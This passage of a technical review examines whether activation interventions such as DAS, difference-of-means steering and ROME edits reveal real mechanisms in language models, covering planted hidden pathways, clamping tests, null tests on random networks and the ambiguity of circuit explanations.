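A divergence is harmless, for many purposes, if it does not affect the result of the later computation. If $\psi$ is everything the model does after the site, adding $v$ is harmless in this sense when $\psi(h + v) = \psi(h)$ for all the states $h$ under study. For example, if the later layers use only the sign of some component, raising it from 2 to 5 leaves the output unchanged, even though this may create a combination of values that no input produces.

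A divergence is *pernicious* if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit, direction or circuit that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the edit. An early example was the dormant direction in GPT-2's MLP, which was found with a trained direction. Grant and colleagues constructed another example with an ordinary difference of means.

Their network receives a state of four numbers and computes three hidden units, replacing negative values by zero:

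$$u_1 = 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5, \quad u_2 = h_2 - 0.5, \quad u_3 = h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4.$$

The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural states, and the difference of means is $v = (0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$.

| State | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A state, (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A state, (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
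| First B state, (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second B state, (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state plus $v$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state plus $v$ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Adding $v$ changes both B states to class A. In the first case it activates only $u_3$, which is zero on every natural state. In the second it activates $u_1$, as one of the natural A states does. So the same vector can produce class A on two inputs through different units, one of which no natural state activates, and the answers alone would not show the difference.

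One proposed safeguard is to project the edited state onto the region between the natural A states. If the effect disappears after this projection, Grant and colleagues take that as confirmation that the divergence caused the effect. However, the average of two natural states can be a state that the network handles badly. In this network, both edited B states project to the midpoint of the two A states, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), whose score is 0, so the projection removes both the success that used $u_1$ and the one that used $u_3$.

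A hidden pathway can also affect behaviour that the researcher didn't test. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third answer, C, which the network normally chooses only when a signal from the context exceeds 1.25. After the edit that activates $u_3$, a signal of 0.75 is enough. A researcher who tested the edit only with signals weaker than 0.75 would miss this change.

Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim being made. In a conference presentation, Grant and colleagues contrast "we have found *a* computational pathway that does X" with "we have found *the* computational pathway that does X". An edit through $u_3$ supports the first claim and undermines the second. The edit may also be acceptable for control if it has been tested in enough contexts. Even a change that a weight matrix cancels completely can matter for a claim about individual weights, because the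 separate products inside the sum have changed.

### Training edits to stay close to natural states

If divergence creates the risk, researchers can penalise it during training. Grant and colleagues do this with the counterfactual latent loss from *Model Alignment Search* (2025), a method for comparing networks. The loss was designed for cases where researchers can't intervene on one of the networks, such as a brain.

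The loss needs an example of what the edited state should look like. Suppose an interchange on the price task is meant to produce a state for "above the lower bound, and below the upper bound". We can collect natural states from prompts where both conditions are true and average them to get a target $h_{CL}$. For an edited state $\hat h$, the loss is

$$L_{CL} = \tfrac12\|\hat h - h_{CL}\|^2 - \tfrac12 \cos(\hat h, h_{CL}),$$

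and training minimises $L_{DAS} + \epsilon L_{CL}$, where $\epsilon$ sets the weight of the new term. When Grant and colleagues added it to Boundless DAS on the price task, small values of $\epsilon$ reduced the divergence without lowering IIA.

They then dropped the DAS loss and tried a version of the other loss that compares only the components DAS assigns to the variables. The new loss doesn't use the model's answers, so the resulting directions count as hand-specified. On a small artificial network with ten classes, the earth mover's distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA was about 99.7% with the usual loss and 99.9% with the new one.

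The new loss also gave directions that transferred better to classes left out of training. Across 30 training runs, divergence during training accounted for 73% of the variation in IIA on those classes. But the runs used three different losses, so some other difference between the losses could have contributed to both the lower divergence and the better transfer.

The method discourages both harmless and pernicious divergence, and a small divergence can still activate a hidden pathway. Its targets can also be averages, which aren't always natural states. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a diffusion model, the kind of network used to generate images, on a language model's states, then uses it to move steered states back towards natural ones. This avoids assuming that natural states form a simple shape, but it still corrects the state at the intervention site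 without checking which pathways the later layers use.

### Planting pathways

To test whether any such check works, researchers need cases where they know the right answer. Liu and Chen created such cases in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, using two tasks. One was to continue "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". The other was subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The keys near the cabinet".

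Each planted unit reads the input $x$ to a later MLP at the last token and computes

$$a = \max(0,\; u^\top x - b),$$

where $u$ is a chosen direction. They set the threshold $b$ slightly above the highest value of $u^\top x$ on any prompt in the benchmark. The unit is therefore silent on all of those prompts, and the model's answers don't change. If an intervention pushes $u^\top x$ past the threshold, the unit switches on and can influence the answer.

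Each modified model had 24 planted units. Half of them read directions along which natural inputs vary a lot, so a push slightly beyond the natural range could activate them. The other half read directions along which natural inputs hardly vary. Some units were set up to favour the answer that an intervention in their direction would normally be expected to produce, while others pushed in random directions.

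The units' outputs took four forms:

- new units that write directly to the model's running total;
- extra input to one existing neuron;
- extra input spread over 64 existing neurons;
- extra input spread over 128 neurons, each limited to values it takes on natural prompts.

In the first three, at least one neuron or unit usually takes a value outside its natural range, whereas in the fourth every neuron has an ordinary value and only the combination of values is unusual.

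Switching the planted units off shows how much each intervention depends on them. Liu and Chen ran about 1.4 million interventions across 928 set-ups. They call a success "pathway-dominated" if the planted units supply more than half of the logit difference in favour of the chosen answer. The following shares are for DAS trained with one of the first three kinds of pathway present:

| Model | Pronouns | Agreement |
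|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

The difference between tasks suggests that training takes whichever route lowers the loss most easily. Liu and Chen think GPT-2 mostly didn't use the planted units on agreement because its own signal for number is strong. Agreement shares were higher in the larger models, but with only four models from three families, we can't attribute the increase to size. With these pathways, DAS succeeded on only 30% to 39% of examples in Qwen2.5-7B, so the high shares there are based on fewer successes.

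Pathways of the fourth kind were much less popular. They dominated 6% to 25% of successes on pronouns and 7% to 38% on agreement.

A direction can work through a shortcut even if it wasn't trained on one. Liu and Chen also trained DAS on the original models, planted the pathways afterwards, and scaled the change along the direction by a random factor between 0.2 and 4. With the first three kinds of pathway, 31% to 77% of the pronoun successes were pathway-dominated. These directions couldn't have been fitted to the planted units, so the likely cause is pushing the state too far. The same could happen with a hand-specified direction at a high strength.

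In a harsher test, DAS could not use the 32 directions along which the states vary most or the direction it had found in the original model. If those directions contain the model's real signal, the restricted search should fail. On the pronoun task, it still succeeded on 8% to 26% of examples, and the planted units dominated at least three quarters of those successes. A researcher who saw only the success rate might conclude that the model stores a second copy of the subject's gender.

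These results are strong evidence that DAS can produce a misleading success when a convenient pathway exists. We can't use them to estimate how often models have such pathways, because Liu and Chen chose how many units to plant and made them strong.

### Why distance is a poor warning

An obvious way to find suspicious successes is to measure how far the edited state lies from natural states. Liu and Chen tried the distance to the nearest natural state and to a flat surface fitted through the 30 nearest ones. They scored each measure by AUROC, which here is the probability that a success through a planted pathway has a larger distance than a genuine success. They counted a success as using a planted pathway if the answer flipped when they switched off the planted units.

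On the pronoun task, the two measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model, which is worse than guessing. Successes through a planted pathway were usually closer to natural states than genuine successes were, probably because a small edit can change the answer when the pathway favours the intended one, while a genuine success may need a larger edit. On the agreement task, both measures scored at most 0.62.

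A direction trained with DAS can also have an unusual effect without an unusually large edit. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that an interchange along one direction adds $d\,d^\top\Delta$, which is never longer than the natural difference $\Delta$ between the two runs. Limiting the length of the edit would therefore not prevent this.

Distance measures also flag harmless edits. In a small artificial network, Liu and Chen set each measure to catch 90% of the pernicious cases, and each then flagged more than 90% of the edits that had no effect on later computation.

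Simple measures of location fail, perhaps because the next layer can transform a state differently even when its overall statistics look typical. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) drew artificial states with the same mean and covariance as natural ones. Natural states usually grew in length as they passed through the middle layers, while the artificial ones often shrank. At the layers where this difference was clearest, the change in length alone distinguished the two kinds with an AUROC between 0.965 and 0.997 in three models. Over more layers, the artificial states behaved more like natural ones, which suggests that later layers correct some divergences.

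Reporting distances is still useful for the narrower purpose of checking whether general disruption explains an effect. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) measured how far steering, patching and added noise moved states in Gemma 3, compared with the natural variation at the same token. The shifts were about as large at a neighbouring control token, where the edits had a very different effect on the model's stated confidence. General disruption is therefore a poor explanation for the result. But this check can't rule out a hidden pathway that starts at the tested token and not at the control token.

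### Testing what later layers do

Liu and Chen instead test whether the answer depends on unusual activity after the intervention site. They record the range of each neuron in the later MLPs at the last token on natural prompts with the same answer, excluding the most extreme 0.2% of values. They then repeat the intervention while keeping each neuron within its range, layer by layer. For example, if a neuron stays between 0 and 2 on natural prompts answered with "she" and the intervention raises it to 7, they set it to 2.

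Let $m$ be the logit difference in favour of the chosen answer after the intervention, and $m_c$ the same quantity with the neurons clamped. Their score, the hidden-pathway contribution, is

$$\frac{\max(0,\; m - m_c)}{\text{median natural logit difference}}.$$

If clamping reduces the difference from 6 to 1, and the natural median is 4, the score is 1.25, which means the intervention has lost more than a typical natural preference. Harmless divergence that has no effect on later neurons gives a score of 0.

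For the three kinds of pathway that push neurons out of range, this score separated wrong successes from genuine ones with an average AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00, depending on the model and task. This separation is partly built into the test, because clamping a new unit whose natural value is always 0 switches it off, which is almost exactly how Liu and Chen determined the right answer. Pooling all the GPT-2 pronoun interventions lowered the AUROC to between 0.68 and 0.77, and repeating one GPT-2 set-up on another graphics processor changed the number of wrong successes from 246 to 66.

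The fourth kind of pathway is a fairer test, and clamping did badly on it, with an AUROC between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. First moving each layer's activity onto a surface fitted through 30 similar natural examples, then clamping, raised AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models and on agreement in Qwen2.5-7B. On pronouns, this method reached only 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen2.5-7B. None of the tests worked reliably for Qwen2.5-7B on pronouns.

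### Penalising unusual activity during training

The same idea can change which direction DAS learns. In GPT-2, Liu and Chen penalised edits that moved the later MLPs' activity away from the subspace it normally occupies for the intended answer. Unlike the counterfactual latent loss, which applies to the edited state itself, this penalty applies to the edit's downstream effects.

On the pronoun task, a modest change to the loss cut the share of successes dominated by visible pathways from 98.5–100% to 4.5–4.7%, while DAS's success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The model's own route was already available, and the new loss was enough to make training use it.

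The penalty worked much less well when the search was barred from the natural route. Restricted DAS succeeded less often, but planted units still dominated 92% to 100% of its remaining pronoun successes. So the penalty can help steer training toward a natural route when one is available, but it doesn't make a success trustworthy when only the shortcut is left. Liu and Chen tested it only in GPT-2, on pathways whose activity the penalty could measure directly.

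### Models with nothing planted

Running the clamping test on the original models comes closest to showing how often this happens in ordinary practice. Liu and Chen looked for successes with a score above 1, meaning that out-of-range activity supplied more than a typical natural logit difference. Their tasks included pronouns, agreement and choosing between two names.

The share was at most 0.8% for whole-state patching, differences of means, DAS, and DAS directions mixed with random ones, in every combination of model and task for which Liu and Chen report results. The highest was for DAS on pronouns in GPT-2. For differences of means the maximum was 0.2%, although they had scaled some of those vectors by a factor of up to 5. In Qwen2.5-7B, all the shares were zero. In a small extra comparison, they found no cases among 591 successes in Qwen2.5-1.5B and one among 599 in its instruction-tuned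 version.

Restricted DAS gave more mixed results. In Pythia-6.9B, it could not use the single direction of greatest variation or the direction DAS had already found. It still succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples, but none of its 2,232 successes scored above 1. The most likely explanation is that the model's signal extends beyond the barred directions. This agrees with an objection Wu and colleagues had raised to illusion arguments, and it means success outside a known direction isn't suspicious by itself.

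In Qwen2.5-7B, the same restriction produced 154 successes on agreement, 49 of which scored above 1, and 71 on pronouns, 10 of which scored above 1. All of these cases came from edits to the last token at layer 20, where whole-state patching and differences of means produced none. The edited states were 2.5 to 7 times as far from the fitted surface of natural states as whole-state patches at the same site. Distance from that surface is therefore a useful warning sign here, although it failed on the planted pathways.

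The neurons involved were also active on natural inputs, but the edits pushed them beyond their usual values. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because there is no planted unit to switch off and clamping can disturb later layers. Even so, these cases are the study's best evidence that a search can find a wrong mechanism in an unmodified model.

### What the 0.8% leaves out

Liu and Chen checked how many known cases of a right answer by the wrong mechanism the same threshold would catch. It caught 80% to 94% of them when the pathways pushed neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed in range. The low figure for ordinary models is therefore good evidence that they lack hidden pathways of the out-of-range kind on these short template sentences, but almost no evidence about pathways that use unusual combinations of ordinary neuron values.

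The test also clamps only MLP neurons at the last token, and in the two largest models it does so only in every second layer. Most importantly, it lets attention change, and Tanyel and Ayvaz found much of DAS's excess effect in attention. At the sites where DAS changed the answer but whole-state patching had no clear effect, holding attention fixed removed 75% of DAS's summed effect.

These findings are compatible. Suppose an edit at "keys" makes a later head attend much more strongly to that word. The head then copies information about grammatical number to the last token, where the MLP neurons may respond just as they do in a natural sentence with the other verb. If they do, every neuron is within its range, so clamping changes nothing even though the head's attention is unusual.

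The two studies also count different things. Liu and Chen include an intervention only if it produces the intended answer, and flag it only if more than a typical natural preference disappears. At the sites where whole-state patching had no clear effect, DAS's effects were mostly a small fraction of the total effect. Turning a clear preference for one answer into an equally clear preference for the other takes the total effect, so changing the model's answer takes about half of it. Most of the DAS interventions at these sites would therefore be too weak to produce the intended answer, and Liu and Chen would exclude them.

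Whether an effect through attention counts as a wrong mechanism again depends on the claim. An attention head that reads grammatical number from the subject may be part of the model's normal computation. An edit that makes the head attend more strongly to the subject could be good evidence of what it reads, but it would be poor evidence that the head attends strongly to the subject without the edit.

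## Do optimized interventions also succeed where there is nothing to find?

In a null test, researchers apply a method where they already know that the hypothesis it is used to test is false. If the method succeeds anyway, its successes elsewhere are weaker evidence. To test an intervention method this way, they can edit a part of the model with no special role in the task, use a model that never learned the task, or try to produce answers that no sensible model would give.

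Optimized interventions can succeed even where there is nothing to find. In one case, training edits to randomly chosen attention heads made a model about as truthful as editing all of its heads did. In another, a flexible enough search reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on language models with random weights. Hand-specified directions produce fewer false successes, though often only because nobody fitted them to the output.

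### Changing a fact in the wrong layer

Facts are convenient for testing location because researchers have separate methods for finding where a model holds a fact, called causal tracing, and for changing the fact. In causal tracing, a model given "The Space Needle is in the city of" might assign "Seattle" a probability of 0.92, and adding noise to the subject's token vectors might lower this to 0.001. The researcher then copies the MLP outputs of a few neighbouring layers from the clean run into the noisy one and measures how much of the probability returns.

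ROME (rank-one model editing) searches for an MLP output that would make the model give a new answer, then changes one weight matrix so that the subject produces that output. Unlike the other interventions in this report, it changes the weights, but it too depends on optimizing for the answer.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared the two methods on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They measured the success of an edit as a share of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability:

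$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}.$$

ROME's rewrite score averaged 99% at layer 6 and was above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Yet causal tracing placed many facts outside the early-to-middle layers that people usually edit. At layer 6, the tracing effect had a correlation of −0.13 with the rewrite score, and at most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

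When almost every edit succeeds, there is little variation to predict, so the low correlations are less surprising than they look. But we can't learn where the model stores a fact from an edit that works almost everywhere. Hase and colleagues also tried four editing methods on five kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening one, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

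Makelov and colleagues explain how an edit can work in a layer that doesn't store the fact. Let $W$ be the matrix that turns an MLP's internal activations $x$ into its output. ROME replaces $W$ with $W + ab^\top$, which adds $(b^\top x)\,a$ to the output. Now consider an edit to the activations that closely resembles an interchange along one direction:

$$x \leftarrow x - (v^\top x)\,v.$$

Here $v$ can have any length. Multiplying by $W$ shows that this edit has the same effect on the MLP's output as changing $W$ to $W - Wv\,v^\top$, which is also a rank-one change.

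Suppose a layer has two activations, the first of which identifies the subject as the Eiffel Tower, and $W = (0, 1)$, so the output depends only on the second. On a sentence about the tower, $x = (1, 0)$ and the output is 0. With $v = (1, -1)$, the edit changes $x$ to $(0, 1)$ and the output to 1. The equivalent weight matrix is $(1, 0)$, which makes the output depend on the first activation instead. The edit works even though the layer never contained the tower's location, because the layer only had to contain something that identifies the tower.

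The first component of $v$ lies in the null space of $W$, and without it the edit would do nothing here. Makelov and colleagues saw the same effect in GPT-2 XL, where they imitated ROME edits by editing the activations. When they removed the null-space part of $v$, every rewrite score fell below 0.001.

A successful edit needs activations that identify the subject and an output direction that later layers respond to. Many MLP layers should have both. The last layer is probably an exception because no attention head follows it to carry information from the subject to the end of the prompt.

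### Random attention heads

Wang and Veitch (2025) ran a more direct test in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They began with inference-time intervention, an existing method for making a model more truthful. The method trains a probe on each attention head's output to distinguish truthful from untruthful answers, keeps the heads with the most accurate probes (16 of 1,024 in Alpaca-7B), and adds a difference-of-means vector to each.

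The evaluation multiplies a truthfulness score by an informativeness score, since a model could be perfectly truthful by never answering a question. Editing the selected heads scored much higher on this measure than editing 16 random sets of 16 heads ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$). Editing random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. This looks like strong evidence that the selected heads are special.

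Wang and Veitch then trained the edits. Let $o$ be the combined output of all the heads in a layer, $W_h$ the matrix through which head $h$ writes to the residual stream $r$, and $S$ the chosen heads. The trained edit is

$$r \leftarrow r + (a^\top o)\sum_{h \in S} W_h b_h.$$

The vectors $b_h$ determine what the edit writes, and $a$ determines how strongly it writes for a given input. Training used pairs of truthful and untruthful answers.

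The trained edit worked about as well at the 16 selected heads as the same kind of edit trained on all the heads. But it often worked just as well at the random heads, where the difference of means had failed. The loss was target-aimed, penalising any distance from a fixed preference for the truthful answer, so an effect-seeking objective can't explain this result.

Of 24 heads chosen at random, 5 matched the full edit when edited alone, and none of the 5 had an accurate probe. If that rate holds across the model, about 200 heads would each match the full edit, so truthfulness can't be located in just one.

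However, these edits are less local than they sound. Wang and Veitch restricted $b_h$ to the chosen heads but not $a$, so the strength of a one-head edit can depend on all 32 heads in its layer. Such an edit trains 4,096 parameters for reading and only 128 for writing. The experiment therefore shows that writing to any one of many heads can make the model more truthful, but not that each of those heads contains the information needed to decide when to write.

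The selected heads did keep a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, which are scored by comparing the probabilities of fixed answers instead of judging what the model writes. The heads may have some special role in this format, but Wang and Veitch don't consider the advantage rigorous evidence of localization.

### A model that has learned nothing

Causal abstraction would allow any invertible function in place of the rotation that DAS trains. Sutter and colleagues call this function an alignment map, $\phi$. They prove that if $\phi$ can be any invertible function, then any algorithm can match any neural network under five assumptions:

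- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different states at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has at least one state that leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables its own place, in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The idea is to build the algorithm into the map $\phi$. Take the name task again, with an algorithm that has one variable for the order of the names. Since every sentence has its own state, $\phi$ can assign each state a two-part code consisting of the order and a number that identifies the sentence. Suppose the base has the code (1, 17) and the source has (0, 42). Replacing the first part of the base's code with the source's gives (0, 17). If no real sentence has this code, we can choose which state $\phi^{-1}$ returns for it. We choose one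 that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts, which is possible by the third assumption. We can do the same for every other combination.

The fifth assumption covers interchanges that change nothing. If the source has the same order as the base, the code stays at (1, 17) and the network gives its ordinary answer, so that answer must already agree with the algorithm.

This argument does not require the network to have a useful representation of the order, because a sufficiently complicated map can calculate the order from the state and then look up a state that produces the right answer. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, the second assumption almost surely holds even for a transformer with random weights.

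The theorem only says that a suitable map exists, so they also trained reversible neural networks as maps, using the usual DAS loss. On the name task, these maps reached 100% IIA on held-out sentences in randomly initialised Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. This goes beyond the theorem, because a random model can't do the task. Fully trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters can't do it either, and the maps could still align the algorithm with them, though less accurately.

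What did change during training was how complicated the map had to be. These are the results for the 410-million-parameter model, which began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps:

| Map | IIA as the model trains |
|---|---|
| Neural network, 8 layers | Near 100% throughout, including at random initialisation |
| Neural network, 4 layers | Mostly near 100%, with a dip at step 1,000 |
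| Neural network, 1 or 2 layers | Reaches 100% later in training |
| Linear | Rises roughly with the model's own accuracy and comes close to 100% only at the end |

Training seems to organise the relevant information so that a simpler map can use it. An IIA of 100% therefore means little unless we also know how flexible the map was. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much added complexity in the map a given improvement in IIA justifies.

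Flexible maps can also hide real differences within a network. On the equality task with two pairs of objects, linear maps had much lower IIA in the third layer than in earlier ones, which suggests that the network had combined the two comparisons by then. With a neural network as the map, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the network combined them.

### Why a linear map is harder to fool

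The theorem relies on choosing the edited state separately for each pair of base and source. A rotation doesn't allow this, because the same direction has to work for every pair, and in a random network there is usually no reason why any direction should.

Two observations support the assumption that models represent variables linearly. Attention heads and MLPs both begin by multiplying the state by a matrix, apart from some rescaling, so they can easily read a variable represented along a direction. Steering with simple averages also succeeds. But an MLP applies a nonlinear function after that multiplication, so it could decode a more complicated representation, and Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found nonlinear ones. If the assumption is wrong for a particular variable, a failed linear search doesn't show that the variable is missing.

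Linear maps can also make a model appear to implement an algorithm it doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical algorithm in which the gender of a noun determines the number of the verb, as in "The man next to the counter is" but "The woman next to the counter are". No competent English model works this way. Yet such a model's states probably contain one direction that distinguishes men from women and another that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. An alignment map can connect these two directions.

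A small calculation shows how. If the map is an invertible matrix but not necessarily a rotation, interchanging one coordinate gives

$$h_b \leftarrow h_b + c\,r^\top(h_s - h_b), \qquad r^\top c = 1.$$

The edit reads along $r$ and writes along $c$, which are the same vector in ordinary DAS. Suppose the first number in the state is −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, and the second is negative for a singular verb and positive for a plural one. The base is "man", with state (−1, −1), and the source is "woman", with state (1, −1). With $r = (1, 0.5)$ and $c = (0, 2)$, the edit adds (0, 4), which makes the verb plural. A rotation that mixes the two directions equally would reach (0, 0), on the border between singular and plural. It would make the verb plural if the first number separated men and women more widely.

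*Parasite Features* reports that DAS found such combinations in agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They resemble the mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction, except that the direction that changes the answer is one the model uses on ordinary sentences. A test for unusually active neurons might therefore miss them.

The "woman … are" example is easy to catch because the unedited model predicts "is" for both men and women. A parasite feature would be harder to notice in an algorithm that gets the ordinary answers right.

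### Does success on new inputs rule this out?

Philosophers faced a similar problem long before language models. If a physical system implements a computation whenever its states can be mapped to the computation's states, then almost any system implements almost any computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) discuss such "triviality arguments" in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They agree that loose restrictions on the mapping could justify too many claims about what a system represents, and argue that the most productive way to study the problem is through generalisation and prediction.

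Testing whether a learned map generalizes is a promising reply to the theorem. A code invented separately for each sentence can't be used to predict anything about a sentence without a code. If a map learned from a limited set of examples predicts the effects of interventions on very different ones, it must have captured some regularity. Sutter and colleagues make the same point about their own results. Their perfect scores were on new sentences, but IIA was low when the training and test sentences used different names. By contrast, the DAS direction that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2's residual stream worked with new names and new sentence templates.

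Generalisation doesn't solve the problem of parasite features, though. A direction that separates male from female nouns probably also works on nouns that weren't in the training data, and a direction that makes verbs plural probably works in new sentences. A combination of the two should therefore generalise as well. Testing on new inputs can expose a map that only fits its training examples, but not one that reliably connects two things the model keeps separate.

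### Arbitrary answers and random networks

Researchers using probes faced a version of this problem first. A probe that identifies parts of speech may be using information in the model's states, or it may have learned which words are usually nouns. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to distinguish the two. They gave each word an arbitrary label, so that "dog" might always be in class 7, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Since these labels have no linguistic meaning, the probe can only succeed by memorising them. CausalGym's selectivity score comes from this work. In an invented example, a probe that scores 97% on the real task and 90% on the control has a selectivity of 7 points. A probe that scores 95% and 70% has a selectivity of 25 points, which is better evidence that the model's states contain information about parts of speech.

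CausalGym's control task required a direction that makes a model say "dog" in place of "he". Such a direction probably works like a parasite feature, with one part that distinguishes the inputs and another that promotes "dog". The control score therefore roughly measures how large an effect DAS can create without a matching mechanism. It isn't an exact correction, because "dog" may be easier or harder to promote than the real answer.

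*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for a more general test. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The equivalent for a neural network is to repeat the whole analysis on copies with random weights. If $T$ measures how well the explanation fits, and there are $B$ random copies, then

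$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies with } T \text{ at least as high}}{B + 1}.$$

With 20 random copies, none of which does as well as the real model, $p = 1/21$, or just under 0.05.

Linear probes on every layer of BERT predicted whether a film review was positive much better than chance, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on 100 randomly initialised copies of the model. Random layers preserve some information about which words a text contains, and that is probably enough to guess its sentiment. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random networks.

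The choice of random network determines what the test can show. In a third experiment, on Pythia-160m, *Dead Salmons* kept the original token vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in the latitude and longitude of named places, and the vectors after the random layers explained 38%. The trained model's final layers explained clearly more than the random ones, so they seem to add information beyond what is in the names themselves.

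Randomising a whole model is a fairly easy test for DAS to pass, because intervening on a single direction can usually do little to produce the target behaviour in a model that can't do the task. Even so, Sutter and colleagues note that some earlier studies found above-chance results on random models. Randomising one component and leaving the rest intact can be more informative. In the earlier GPT-2 experiment, which randomised only an MLP, DAS failed this test because it found a direction with an even larger effect than in the trained MLP.

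### Many explanations can pass the same test

Even when a network has a real mechanism, more than one explanation can fit it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check exhaustively. One computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, using two hidden layers of three neurons each. They tried two algorithms that break XOR into different simpler steps, and looked for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate results. They found 159 ways to assign neurons to these results with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

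They also searched in the opposite order, first finding parts of the network that compute XOR by themselves and then interpreting their neurons. They found 85 such parts, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. The searches didn't use gradient descent, so the ambiguity comes from the tests, which allow many answers, rather than from optimization.

The ambiguity grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions.

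It's hard to know how far this applies to language models. Two true-or-false inputs allow only four cases, or 16 pairs of base and source (ignoring slight noise in the inputs), so it isn't surprising that many explanations fit. Language allows far more varied tests, but larger models also have more places to look. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in just the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

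More informative interventions can sometimes rule out competing explanations. *Dead Salmons* describes a network that copies an input $X$ to two units, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either is 1. If we switch off one unit, the other still produces the right answer, so "the network uses $A$" and "the network uses $B$" both fit the result. Setting $A$ to 1 when $X$ is 0 changes the output to 1, which rules out the explanation that only $B$ matters. The same test on $B$ rules out the explanation that only $A$ matters. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the explanations.

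Confirming an algorithm is also different from finding its parts. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if a model and an algorithm agree under all corresponding interventions, this agreement does not show where the model represents each variable. Researchers have to specify the location as part of the hypothesis, and the XOR results show that several locations may then pass the test.

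### Do hand-specified directions do better?

The trained edit worked even at random attention heads, where the difference of means had little effect. Wang and Veitch don't think the weak effect of the difference of means there shows that the selected heads are special. The method chose heads where a probe could distinguish truthful answers, and a difference of means is a better estimate at those heads than at heads where the two kinds of answer look alike. The result may therefore mostly reflect where the information is easy to read. It is still more informative than the trained edit's success, which barely depended on which heads were used.

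A difference of means has an unfair advantage in tests with arbitrary answers because it doesn't use the answers. Changing "he" to "dog" leaves the direction unchanged, and there is no reason for that direction to promote "dog", so passing the test takes no special insight into the model. The same applies to the imaginary rule about women and plural verbs. Adding the average difference between sentences about women and sentences about men should not make a verb plural unless the model connects women with plural verbs or the sentences also differed in number.

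Random networks are a harder case. The probes that did no better on BERT than on its random copies were also hand-specified, so finding a direction that separates two classes is weak evidence that training put it there. An intervention is a stricter test because it must also change the answer in the predicted way. In a random network, a difference of means might still change the answer slightly, but it would be about as likely to push it the wrong way as the right way. A single small effect with the predicted sign could therefore easily be luck, but ten independent effects would all have the predicted sign by chance only about once in a thousand times.

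Hand-specified interventions produce fewer false successes than optimized ones, but they also miss more real ones. In the original study of inference-time intervention, adding difference-of-means vectors to every head made the model no more truthful than adding them to the selected heads. Wang and Veitch's trained edit to all the heads did far better, so the model was capable of a much larger improvement than the hand-specified vectors had produced.

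## Can one intervention give both control and understanding?

Wang and Veitch's trained edits gave much more control than difference-of-means vectors, but they worked at so many attention heads that their success revealed little about any one head. Researchers have tried to get both control and understanding by changing the training objective, adding tests for side effects, searching for inputs instead of edits, or explaining a vector once it works.

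### Aiming at what a real input produces

In 2026 Bao, who also led the work on steering vectors for four prompt tokens, proposed a variant of DAS called CDAS. The concern behind it, as Tanyel and Ayvaz describe it, is that training to maximise an answer's probability makes steering prone to overfitting. CDAS performs the same interchange as DAS, but trains it to reproduce the source run's whole distribution over next tokens. If $p$ is the edited model's distribution and $q$ the source run's, the loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

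$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac12\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac12\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m = \tfrac12(p+q).$$

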